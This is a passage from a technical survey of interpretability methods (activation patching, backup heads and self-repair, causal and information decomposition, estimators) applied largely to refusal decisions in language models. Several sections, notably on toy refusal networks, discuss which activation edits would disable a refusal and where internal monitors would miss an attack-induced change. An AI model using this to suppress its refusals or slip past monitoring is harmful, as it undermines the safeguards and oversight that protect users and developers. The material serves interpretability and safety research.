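$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M\in C}\text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T\subseteq C,\;|T|\ge 2}\text{xINT}(T).$$

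Each cross-interaction xINT is the part of a group's effect that its smaller subgroups don't explain. In the example with a majority of three copies, noising one copy has no effect, so each single-copy term is 0. Noising any two copies changes the decision, so each of the three pairs adds 1. The triple adds −2 to correct for overcounting, which brings the total to 1, the effect of noising all three copies. The formula has a term for every subset, so its length roughly doubles with each extra component.

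The cross-interaction between two components is the amount by which noising one increases the effect of noising the other. It is positive for two copies in an OR arrangement, where INT is negative.

The interaction terms can be large in a real model. Noising the 26 IOI heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Noising all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, which implies a cross-interaction of −2.52 between the two groups. The 118 heads outside the circuit therefore push the model towards the correct name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised. An auditor who noised only the supposed circuit would overestimate the damage from noising every head.

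In these knockouts, the researchers patched each head at all token positions together, so the results show which heads the decision depends on, but not which positions. The group formula is algebraic, so it would also hold for single cells, but there are far more cells than heads. The figures are also averages, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the pure effect varied so much between prompts that its standard deviation exceeded its mean.

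### Finding backup heads

Removing a component alone may do little damage if it has a backup, which is called self-repair. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers reduces the IOI logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads by removing groups of heads and looking for changes. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the name movers and these backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

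Gong and colleagues avoid searching every group by starting from a known set of components. They remove each remaining head once from the intact model and once from the model without the known set, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. They prove that some such comparison is necessary. A completely inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed as a head that does nothing, so no score computed for single heads in the intact model can tell them apart.

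A randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on which heads were removed first, and the figure fell to about 40% when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths. When they removed the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, the logit difference dropped by a further 0.90, so these eight heads were doing much of the repair.

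The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. A head's growth agreed with its measured contribution to repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Researchers also have to find the primary components before they can use the method.

### Is self-repair a reaction to damage?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a "backup" head is already responding to another component before that component fails, and that the size of the response depends on the size of the intervention.

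They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these core neurons gradually from their value on one statement to their value on a matched statement of the opposite kind. They describe each setting by a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite value. The contribution of a later unit $r$ was approximately a straight line:

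$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit counteracts the core's signal even in the intact model. The counteraction weakens along with the signal, so the unit appears to compensate for the loss although no new mechanism has become active. Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two other doses well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

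On this view, ordinary ablation applies a dose of unmeasured size. Suppose a core neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 3, so the false statement corresponds to a dose of −1, and setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −3. Ablation therefore pushes the neuron three times as far from neutral as the false statement does, well outside the range in which the straight line holds.

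The size of the change matters even when contributions are additive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching one component can reverse a decision even when deleting any single component doesn't. Suppose a model refuses when the values in three cells have a positive sum. Each value is −1 on a harmless prompt and 3 on a harmful one. Patching one value from the harmful prompt into the harmless run makes the sum 1, so the model refuses. Deleting one value instead leaves a sum of −2, so the model still complies.

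### Where the accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant heads that become active after damage. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten IOI heads and found that seven followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. They interpret this as a response that was present all along.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The finding that backups respond to losing the name movers, but not to equally severe damage elsewhere, fits both accounts, because a standing response would also be tied to particular heads. In Gong and colleagues' own measurements, the documented backups already added 0.57 to the logit difference before the removal and added 1.68 after it. Their contribution also rose step by step as more name movers were removed. This looks more like a graded response than a switch. But three of the ten heads did not follow the trend, and the other evidence for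 a graded response comes from a single true-or-false task, so it is too early to explain all self-repair this way.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair into parts. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the name the model is about to choose. When the researchers switched off ten heads that retrieve the correct name in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, about a third, larger contributions from other components for 0.51, and normalisation for the rest. The 0.51 might still come from standing responses of the kind that Ahmad and colleagues describe, since switching a head off completely gives only one point on its line.

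Studies also disagree about which heads are backups. Four of the eight documented backups behave like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the name movers changed the effects of three of these four by at most 0.02. The effect of L10H2, which attends to both names, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). Gong and colleagues' score includes changes in the logits of all tokens, so a head can rank highly because of changes that don't affect the difference between the two names' logits. This may explain part of the disagreement, and different ways of ablating heads may explain more.

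Repair also seems to shrink with scale. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the whole loss and slightly more, while the 12-billion-parameter model was left with a loss of 0.38. The larger model still had useful backups, since preventing selected heads from adjusting increased the damage from 0.58 to 0.88 in a test with a direct loss of 0.85. All of these tests used IOI sentences, so they don't show how much a large model would repair a damaged refusal.

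Under either account, a small effect from noising a component doesn't show that the component contributed little to the decision in the intact model.

### Decomposing causal effects

Jansma applies the lattice of information decomposition to interventions. The decomposition starts from each source's causal power, which is the largest change in the expected outcome that can result from setting the source to one value instead of another. The redundant power of two sources is the smaller of their separate powers, and the unique and synergistic parts follow by subtraction, as with MMI.

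For example, suppose an OR gate has two independent inputs, each equal to 1 with probability $p$. Changing one input affects the output only if the other is 0, so each input has a power of $1-p$. Changing both can always change the output, so their joint power is 1.

| Gate | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $1-p$ | 0 | $p$ |
| AND | $p$ | 0 | $1-p$ |
| XOR (1 if the inputs differ) | $\lvert 1-2p\rvert$ | 0 | $1-\lvert 1-2p\rvert$ |
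| Copy of the first input | 0 | 1, to the first input | 0 |

The result for a gate therefore depends on the inputs it usually receives. With $p = 0.5$, control over XOR is entirely synergistic. With $p = 0.1$, 80% of the power is redundant, because changing either input usually changes the output when the other is nearly always 0.

Jansma also tried the method on a small language model that rates sentiment, adding words to 25 opening phrases such as "this movie is". In "horribly bad", the two words had a strong redundant negative effect. In "really bad", the effect was unique to "bad". "Not bad" had a strong positive synergistic effect, along with a redundant negative one, because the model rated each word as negative by itself. These interventions changed words in the input, so they show how words at different positions combine, but not which cells inside the model combine them.

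The definition has the same weakness as MMI because it compares the sizes of effects but not their kinds. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two inputs that can each be 0 or 1. Each input has a power of 1, and together they have a power of 2. The decomposition then gives 1 unit of redundancy and 1 of synergy, even though each input contributes separately and their patching interaction is zero.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) define the unique, redundant and synergistic parts of a feature's contribution differently. They measure how much the feature improves a model's prediction when it is added to each possible set of other features, with absent features replaced by typical values. The unique part is the smallest improvement. The redundant part is the improvement from the feature alone minus the smallest improvement, and the synergistic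 part is the largest improvement minus the improvement from the feature alone. For a decision that depends on whether three bits have an even sum, each bit's contribution is entirely synergistic, whereas standard scores for pairs of features are either zero or misleading. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ sets to test, or 1,024 for ten features. They report that the method separates redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs in GPT-2's IOI circuit.

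### Causal and informational redundancy

Two cells are informationally redundant about a decision to the extent that an observer could learn the same thing about the decision from either one, on prompts drawn from a given distribution. They are causally redundant, in Jansma's sense, to the extent that someone could change the decision by setting either one alone. The two amounts can differ widely. For the XOR gate with $p = 0.1$, 31% of the information about the output is redundant under all three definitions from earlier, compared with 80% of the causal power.

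Engineers call a system redundant when it keeps working after one part fails, which is close to the opposite of causal redundancy. If a model refuses when either of two copies holds 1, and both nearly always do, changing one copy doesn't stop the refusal. Both have to change, so Jansma's decomposition classes nearly all of the causal power as synergistic.

Suppose that two cells always hold the same bit, which is 1 on half of all prompts. A model could use them in at least three ways:

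| The model refuses if | Informational redundancy | Causal power | Noise only the first cell in a refusal | Noise only the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first cell is 1 | 1 bit | All unique to the first cell | Complies | Refuses |
| Either cell is 1 | 1 bit | Half redundant, half synergistic | Refuses | Refuses |
| Both cells are 1 | 1 bit | Half redundant, half synergistic | Complies | Complies |

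The three models behave identically on every prompt, and their two cells have the same joint distribution with the decision, so no probe or information decomposition of these cells can tell the models apart. A monitor would work equally well at either cell in all three, but editing the second cell alone would stop refusals only in the third model. To find out which model they have, researchers must make the two cells disagree, which puts the model in a state that no prompt produces.

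## What does each method say about the same small network?

Two cells can hold identical information about a refusal whether the refusal depends on both cells, either one, or one in particular. Probing, attention tracing and patching respond to different parts of such an arrangement, and the differences are easiest to see when we know the mechanism in advance. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends developing interpretability methods on small models with built-in redundant causes before scaling the methods up. The five networks below are small enough to work through by hand.

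### Five networks with the same behaviour

Let $F$ be a fair random bit that the prompt determines, equal to 1 if the model refuses the request and 0 if it answers. One position, the reader, attends to two cells in the layer below, $P_1$ and $P_2$, with a weight of one half each. The reader's feed-forward block then computes the decision from the contents of these cells, and nothing else affects the result.

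| Network | $P_1$ holds | $P_2$ holds | The model refuses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cell | $F$ | An unrelated random bit | $P_1$ is 1 |
| OR | $F$ | $F$ | Either cell is 1 |
| AND | $F$ | $F$ | Both cells are 1 |
| Unused copy | $F$ | $F$ | $P_1$ is 1 |
| XOR | A random bit $R$ | $R$ XOR $F$ | The cells differ |

The XOR network is the access-code example again. $P_1$ holds the stored digit, $P_2$ holds the typed digit, and the model refuses if they don't match. The output always equals $F$ in all five networks, so no test of behaviour on ordinary prompts can distinguish them.

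A transformer could implement any of the five. In a one-layer toy model, Chen and colleagues built AND as $\max(0,\,x-1)$ and OR as $1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, where $x$ is the sum of two inputs. Subtracting AND from OR gives XOR. For the two networks that ignore $P_2$, the attention head must write the two bits to separate entries of the reader's vector so that the feed-forward block can use one without the other.

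### Information, probes and attention

In the single-cell network, $P_1$ provides 1 bit about the decision and $P_2$ provides none, so the bit is unique to $P_1$. Under every definition without negative parts, the bit is redundant when both cells hold $F$ and synergistic in the XOR network, as in the earlier examples. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) uses identical copies and XOR to show how any decomposition should behave.

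*Multivariate information measures* (2011) uses a gate that follows only one of its inputs, like the single-cell network, to show what the decomposition adds to older measures. One of these, interaction information, measures only the difference between redundancy and synergy, so it is zero for the single-cell network.

When both cells hold $F$, a linear probe at either one is always right. In the single-cell network, it is always right at $P_1$ and right half the time at $P_2$. In the XOR network, it is right half the time at each. As with the two digits earlier, a linear probe on both XOR cells together also fails. A linear probe on the reader's cell works once the feed-forward block has compared the two values. A plot of probe accuracy by layer would therefore show the XOR decision appearing suddenly at the reader, even though the two cells below already determined it.

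In every network, attention rollout gives each cell a share of 0.25 and the reader's own position 0.5. Weighting attention by the value vectors doesn't help distinguish the OR, AND and unused-copy networks. Their cells have the same contents and their heads can be identical, so the reader receives the same vector in all three. They differ only in the feed-forward block, which these scores leave out.

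### Patching and causal power

For patching, the clean prompt is one the model refuses, and the corrupted prompt is one it answers. An effect of 1 means the patch changes the decision.

In the single-cell and unused-copy networks, patching $P_1$ changes the decision under both denoising and noising, while patching $P_2$ never does. The readers in these two networks follow the same rule, so the copy in $P_2$ makes no difference. As before, patching one cell at a time has an effect only under denoising in the OR network and only under noising in the AND network.

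Mueller compares the OR arrangement to two children throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. A test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause, so Mueller likewise recommends testing in both directions.

The difference between OR and AND disappears if researchers pool clean prompts that the model refuses with clean prompts that it answers. Each network gives the same result on refused prompts as the other gives on answered prompts, so noising either cell changes half of the decisions on average in both networks.

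Jansma's decomposition of causal power also gives the same result for OR and AND, with half the power redundant and half synergistic. All the power is unique to $P_1$ in the single-cell and unused-copy networks, and all of it is synergistic in the XOR network.

The table gives results for $P_1$ first and $P_2$ second. The XOR patching results are averages over prompts with freshly drawn digits.

| Network | Information | Probe accuracy | Rollout | Noising | Denoising | Causal power |
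|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cell | Unique to $P_1$ | 100%, 50% | 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Unique to $P_1$ |
| OR | Redundant | 100%, 100% | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Half redundant, half synergistic |
| AND | Redundant | 100%, 100% | 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Half redundant, half synergistic |
| Unused copy | Redundant | 100%, 100% | 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Unique to $P_1$ |
| XOR | Synergistic | 50%, 50% | 0.25, 0.25 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | Synergistic |

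The even split for OR and AND depends on Jansma's definition. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, set the sources to independent, uniformly random values and measure their mutual information with the output. They count the information each source provides alone as unique and the remainder as synergistic, so redundancy is always zero. For AND, this gives 0.311 unique bits for each cell and 0.189 synergistic bits, and OR gives the same figures by symmetry. The total is 0.811 bits instead of 1 because independent inputs make one outcome three times as common as the other. For the other three networks, the two methods agree.

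Under all three definitions compared earlier, an AND gate with independent inputs has 0.311 bits of redundancy, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' argument that redundancy vanishes because the sources are independent. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* separates source redundancy, which is already in the inputs, from mechanistic redundancy, which comes from the way the gate combines them. Making the inputs independent removes only source redundancy. With two sources, Yang and colleagues' synergy is better understood as synergy minus mechanistic redundancy, which here is 0.5 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits.

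### The choice of the second prompt

In the XOR network, the patching result depends on the prompt that supplies the replacement activations. Suppose the stored digit is 0 and the typed digit is 1, so the model refuses. The table shows the result of noising one cell with activations from each possible second prompt.

| Second prompt (stored, typed) | Its own decision | Noise $P_1$ | Noise $P_2$ |
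|---|---|---|---|
| Only the typed digit changes (0, 0) | Complies | Refuses | Complies |
| Only the stored digit changes (1, 1) | Complies | Complies | Refuses |
| Both digits change (1, 0) | Refuses | Complies | Complies |

Keeping the stored digit $R$ the same in every pair puts the whole effect at $P_2$, as in a network that reads $P_2$ and ignores $P_1$. Keeping the typed digit the same instead puts the whole effect at $P_1$, exactly as in the single-cell network. Redrawing $R$ at random gives each cell an average effect of one half, because half of the pairs with different decisions share $R$ and the other half share the typed digit.

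Noising and denoising agree in each of these pairs, so the interaction effect is zero, even though each cell is useless without the other. The XOR decision changes only when exactly one digit changes, so one cell is always the same in both runs. This is one of the conditions under which Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero.

The pair in the last row does reveal the interaction. The model refuses both prompts, but patching either cell alone makes it comply. With refusal counted as 1, the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$. In the other four networks, no single-cell patch between two prompts with the same decision has any effect. Such pairs therefore distinguish XOR from the other four networks, but the usual design excludes them because it requires prompts with different outcomes.

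Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. In a prompt about which country someone leads, replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" can locate components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task.

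Heimersheim and Nanda recommend closely matched prompts for exploring a model and varied ones for confirming a hypothesis. In the XOR network, prompts that differ only in the typed digit would suggest that $P_2$ alone makes the decision. Noising $P_1$ with activations from varied prompts would refute this hypothesis, because the decision would change about half the time. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the method of corruption and the choice of metric can also change the conclusions drawn about real language models.

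### Averages that hide the mechanism

In a sixth network, both cells hold $F$ and each adds half a point to a refusal score. Noising or denoising either cell changes the score by one half, and the interaction is zero. The average results are the same as for the XOR network, although this additive network has two interchangeable copies of $F$ and the XOR network has no information in either cell alone. The individual pairs differ, because every pair in the additive network gives one half at each cell, whereas every pair with different decisions in the XOR network gives 1 at one cell and 0 at the other.

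Chen and colleagues' method for classifying connections has no category for XOR. It assigns connections to an additive gate, called an ADDER, if both noising and denoising find them. The XOR cells have average effects of one half in both directions, so they would probably be classified as ADDER too. The classification also depends on the thresholds for keeping connections. If the researchers keep many more connections under noising than under denoising, some additive ones look like ANDs, so they keep the same number under both.

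Additive copies may be more common than true ORs. In 2024 Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model, and expected that components with the same effect would often each add a measurable amount. Chen and colleagues later tested their classification in GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the right name. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect. Removing two connections from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two from an additive gate did much more damage than removing one. Additive gates also contributed most to the output. These results fit the three categories, but they aren't fully independent evidence, because the researchers had already used similar interventions to assign the connections.

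### Which tests separate the five networks

Neither information decomposition nor probing can distinguish the OR, AND and unused-copy networks, because their cells have the same joint distribution with the decision. The result of single-cell patching depends on the reader's rule and on how the cells change between prompts. Patching can't distinguish the single-cell network from the unused-copy network, because both readers use only $P_1$. An auditor therefore needs patching and at least one of the other two methods.

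Probing both cells and then noising each one is enough:

1. If only the probe at $P_1$ succeeds, the network is the single-cell one.
2. If neither succeeds, it is XOR.
3. If both succeed, noise each cell separately during a refusal. The refusal survives both patches in the OR network and neither patch in the AND network. In the unused-copy network it survives only the patch to $P_2$.

Combining the information decomposition with Jansma's separates almost as many cases but can't distinguish OR from AND. Adding rollout to either combination doesn't help. In a real model, failure at both cells would be less conclusive, since the decision might depend on cells that the auditor hasn't examined. A nonlinear probe on both cells together would show whether those two cells determine the decision.

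The five networks need different monitors and edits. In the single-cell network, $P_1$ is the right place for both. In the OR network, a monitor works at either cell, but stopping refusals requires changing both. In the AND network, an attacker can stop the refusal by suppressing either cell. In the unused-copy network, a monitor at $P_2$ works on ordinary prompts, but if an attack or further training changes only $P_1$, the monitor will still report the decision the model would have made without that change. The XOR network needs a monitor that reads both cells, and flipping either bit reverses the decision.

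Patching one cell in the OR, AND and unused-copy networks can create a state that no ordinary prompt produces, because both cells always hold $F$ in ordinary runs and so never disagree. Training would then have put no direct pressure on how the model handles a disagreement, and whether it behaves like OR or AND could be an accident. The difference between OR and AND still matters for edits and attacks, which can make the cells disagree. The single-cell and XOR networks don't have this limitation, because ordinary prompts produce all four combinations of the two bits, so a patched run is in a state that some prompt would produce.

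Real cells contain thousands of numbers, so one pair can fit several of these descriptions at once. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* gives an example in which each source holds two independent bits. The target consists of the first bit from each source and the XOR of their second bits. Each source provides one bit of unique information, and the third bit is synergistic. Separate probes would recover the two unique bits but miss the synergistic one, and good scores at both cells could hide this.

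Interaction effects are also harder to interpret in a trained model. In the small networks, the cross-interaction between two cells (how much noising one increases the effect of noising the other) is positive for OR and negative for AND. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative values for all 36 pairs of a head that suppresses the repeated name and an earlier head that supplies it with information, as we would expect if both heads in each pair were needed. The same suppression heads had positive values with two heads that push the model towards the wrong name, even though the two kinds of head are not interchangeable. Noising one suppression head halved the harm that the two heads did, which gives the same sign as redundancy would.

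## Can these quantities be estimated on a large model's activations?

Each of the five small networks had two cells that each held one bit. In a large model, the 6,400 cells of a 200-token prompt form about 20.5 million pairs and 44 billion triples. If estimating the decomposition for one pair took a second, one processor would need 237 days for all the pairs. If each cell contains 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, the activations for 10,000 prompts take up about 520 gigabytes.

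Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources, so researchers mostly estimate it for two sources at a time. Even with two, estimation is difficult because they have to infer the probabilities from a limited number of prompts.

### False synergy from small samples

The simplest estimator sorts each source's values into bins, counts how often each bin occurs with each decision, and treats these frequencies as the true probabilities. This "plug-in" estimate is usually too high, because chance fluctuations in the counts look like a relation between the source and the decision. If the two are in fact unrelated, the average error is approximately

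$$\frac{(k-1)(m-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where $k$ is the number of bins, $m$ the number of possible decisions and $N$ the number of samples.

Suppose two sources, each with 10 bins, are unrelated to a yes-or-no decision. With 1,000 samples, the estimate of the information each source carries about the decision is too high by 9/1,386, or about 0.0065 bits. The pair has 100 combinations of bins, so the estimate for both together is too high by 99/1,386, or about 0.071 bits. Subtracting the two single-source errors from the joint error leaves about 0.06 bits of spurious net synergy (synergy minus redundancy).

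Finer bins make this far worse. With 100 bins per source, there are 10,000 combinations for 1,000 samples, and about 90% of the samples have a combination that no other sample shares. A combination that occurs only once appears to determine the decision completely. The joint estimate is about 0.95 bits, while each source alone seems to provide only about 0.07 bits, so two sources unrelated to the decision would look almost like the XOR network.

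Coarser bins reduce the error but lose real information, and even they can't be applied to a whole cell directly, because splitting each of its 4,096 numbers into just "high" and "low" gives $2^{4096}$ combinations. Linear probes have a similar problem. With 1,000 prompts, a linear probe on 4,096 numbers can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, so its training loss doesn't measure the information in the cell.

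### Clustering and convex optimisation

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, developed two estimators for Bertschinger and colleagues' definition. One of them, CVX, has four steps:

1. Bin or cluster each source's values, so that each source has a small number of possible values.
2. Count how often each combination of the two sources' values and the decision occurs.
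3. Consider every joint distribution that preserves each source's relation to the decision, and find the one that leaves the most uncertainty about the decision once both sources are known.
4. Calculate the four parts from that distribution.

The search in step 3 is a convex problem, so a standard solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. It works for up to about 100 values per variable. Halder and colleagues also convert continuous vectors to discrete values before decomposing the information in a model's reasoning steps.

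CVX assumes that clustering preserves the information relevant to the decision. Clusters tend to follow the largest differences between activations, such as topic or language, so a single cluster may contain both refusals and compliances. Clustering can also make one kind of information look like another. Suppose one cell contains both digits of the access-code example and another contains only the typed digit. The first cell has 1 bit of unique information about whether the digits match. If its clusters distinguish only the values of the stored digit, that bit will appear synergistic.

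### BATCH

Liang and colleagues' other estimator, BATCH, uses neural networks instead of bins:

1. Train a separate classifier on each source to predict the probability of each decision.
2. Take a batch of examples. Two networks score every pairing of a first-source vector with a second-source vector, for each possible decision. The scores form a table that represents a candidate joint distribution.
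3. Rescale the table's rows and columns in turn until they agree with the classifiers from step 1. This procedure, Sinkhorn's algorithm, keeps each source's relation to the decision fixed.
4. Adjust the networks to maximise redundancy minus synergy in the table. Redundancy is the same for every permitted distribution, so this makes synergy as small as possible.
5. Repeat with more batches, then calculate the four parts.

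The sources can be continuous vectors of any fixed size, but the decision must have a finite number of outcomes.

Both estimators gave the correct values for OR, AND and XOR gates with independent inputs. Liang and colleagues then generated high-dimensional sources from hidden vectors of 50 numbers. They made the label depend on hidden content that both sources shared, that only one source contained, or that was split between the two.

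| The label depends on | Reference value | CVX estimate | BATCH estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared content | 0.58 redundant | 0.16 redundant, 0.05 synergistic | 0.29 redundant, 0.04 unique |
| The first source's content | 0.56 unique | 0.16 unique, 0.05 synergistic | 0.30 unique |
| Both sources' separate content | 0.56 synergistic | 0.14 synergistic, 0.07 redundant, 0.01 unique | 0.15 synergistic, 0.11 redundant, 0.04 unique |

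BATCH seems to find only about half of the information, but the reference values may be too high. Liang and colleagues calculated them from the best trained models' accuracy (67–75%), using an upper limit on mutual information. If 75% is the best possible accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no label, the mutual information could be between 0.19 and 0.5 bits.

The last row shows a different problem. BATCH classed only half of the information it found as synergistic. Some of the redundancy may be real, since even independent sources can share information about a label that depends on both, as in the AND example. But without a reference value, a researcher could easily mistake this case for one with substantial duplication.

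Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, adapted BATCH to models that answer questions about pictures, with the picture and the question as the two sources. They used multiple-choice questions because clustering free-form answers would have made the results depend on the clustering. They trained the estimator's networks on 1,500 to 3,246 examples per dataset and calculated the parts of the decomposition on separate examples.

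Xiu and colleagues averaged each source's token vectors to get vectors of fixed size, and *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) did the same. Averaging discards the positions, so a study of where information is would have to use single cells or concatenate the vectors of a short span.

Xiu and colleagues also needed the probability of each answer given only one source, so they replaced the other source's vectors with random noise and recorded the model's answers. The resulting estimate may differ from the true conditional probability. For example, a model might always answer "no" when the picture is noise, even if the question alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely. The decomposition therefore depends partly on how the model reacts to an unusual input.

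### Gaussian estimators

If the target is jointly Gaussian with each source, their covariances determine the redundant and unique parts, so there is no need to bin the data. In *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) used gradient descent to search for the least synergistic Gaussian distribution. To test the method, they started with a small system whose answer was known and repeatedly doubled it by adding an independent copy, which should double every part of the decomposition. The estimates doubled as expected for variables with up to 128 dimensions.

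Venkatesh and colleagues could not prove that the least synergistic distribution is itself Gaussian, so their results were only bounds. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, proved that a Gaussian solution always exists. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, then found a formula that replaces the search and is more than 100 times faster in high dimensions. (BROJA is another name for Bertschinger and colleagues' definition.) Let $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ be the covariance matrices of the target that remain after seeing the first or the second source, and let $\lambda_i$ be the solutions of $\Gamma_2 v = \lambda\,\Gamma_1 v$. Then

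$$U_1 = \tfrac12\sum_i \max(0,\log_2\lambda_i), \qquad U_2 = \tfrac12\sum_i \max(0,-\log_2\lambda_i).$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the ratio of the variances that the two sources leave along one direction of the target, and the source that leaves less variance has the unique information for that direction. Suppose the target has two independent components, each with variance 1. One cell reduces the variance of the first component to ¼ and gives no information about the second, while another cell does the reverse. The values of $\lambda$ are 4 and ¼, so each cell has 1 bit of unique information and the redundancy is zero. MMI would give 1 bit of redundancy.

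Gaussian estimators suit refusal less well. If the target is a single number, such as the difference between the logits for refusing and complying, there is only one $\lambda$, so at least one of the cells has no unique information, as under MMI. Gaussian estimators also can't detect an XOR relation, because they use only covariances. Whether two random digits match has zero covariance with either digit, so the estimated information is zero even for both digits together. These estimators can still detect synergy from addition or subtraction.

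For non-Gaussian data, Zhao and colleagues train normalising flows, invertible networks that make each variable's distribution more Gaussian. Invertible functions preserve mutual information, but they can't turn a yes-or-no label into a continuous variable. Gaussian estimates can still be useful when the data are only roughly Gaussian. Venkatesh and colleagues' estimates closely matched the true values on simulated counts of nerve-cell spikes, which are not Gaussian, but they used a million samples.

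Small samples cause false synergy here too. If the target is a single number unrelated to the $D$ source numbers, the information estimated from $N$ samples is still about $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-D/N)$ bits. With 10,000 prompts, one cell of 4,096 numbers appears to provide 0.38 bits and two cells together appear to provide 1.23 bits, which gives a false net synergy of $1.23 - 2(0.38) = 0.47$ bits.

Venkatesh and colleagues correct for this by calculating what fraction of the estimated total information is bias and removing the same fraction from its non-synergistic part. In 100 random draws from each of two systems with ten numbers per variable, the corrected estimates were close to the true values even for small samples. They call the correction heuristic because they have no proof that it works in general. Before analysing recordings from mouse brains, they reduced each brain region to ten principal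 components, the directions in which activity varies most. A researcher could reduce cells in the same way, but might lose a refusal signal that varies little compared with everything else in the cell.

### Two probes that must agree

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant Information Neural Estimation*, estimate redundancy by training two probes, one on each source. The probes have to predict the target well and also give the same prediction as each other. Training minimises

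$$\tfrac12(L_1 + L_2) + \beta\,D,$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the probes' cross-entropy losses, $D$ is the average difference between their predictions, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for disagreeing. The redundancy is the target's entropy minus the average of the two losses. Ordinary probes estimate how much each source provides in total, and subtraction gives the unique parts. Kleinman and colleagues raise $\beta$ gradually, because a high penalty at the start can push both probes into giving the same answer for every input.

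On small examples, the method gave 0.977 bits where the true redundancy was 1, 0.984 where it was 0.99, and 0.006 where it was 0. For AND it gave 0.007, while the three definitions compared earlier all give 0.311. The method uses a stricter definition, under which the redundancy of AND is 0, because the two probes can always make the same prediction only if that prediction is constant. Gottwald and Braun's definition also gives 0.

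This strictness matters when two cells hold imperfect copies. Suppose each holds one bit that matches the decision 95% of the time, with independent errors, so the cells disagree on 9.5% of prompts. For any $\beta$ above about 7, the loss is lowest when both probes ignore their cells and always predict 50%, so the estimated redundancy is zero. Yet at least 0.55 bits must be redundant under every definition without negative parts. Kleinman and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 15 on the small examples and 50 in most experiments. Researchers who use this method should therefore also calculate the lower limit on redundancy from separate probes.

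*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) applies the method to language models that developers have tried to make forget some of their training data. The sources are the final-layer activations for the same input before and after unlearning, and the target is whether the input belongs to the data the model should forget. Both probes are logistic regressions. Goel and colleagues argue that the estimate is a lower bound on redundancy, so a high value is a reliable warning that information remains. But if the redundancy estimate is too low, subtracting it makes the original model's unique information too high. They interpret this unique information as the knowledge that unlearning removed, so this error would make unlearning look more successful than it was.

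Other estimators for continuous variables avoid both the Gaussian assumption and the agreement penalty. Pakman et al. (2021), in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, model how the variables depend on each other separately from how each one is distributed. Their results agree well with known Gaussian values, but Venkatesh and colleagues expect the method to be too slow in high dimensions. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) uses distances between neighbouring data points to estimate the kind of redundancy that Matthias and colleagues defend, which can be negative. Distances become less informative as dimensions increase, so this approach is also better suited to a few selected directions than to whole cells.

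### What a sample can prove

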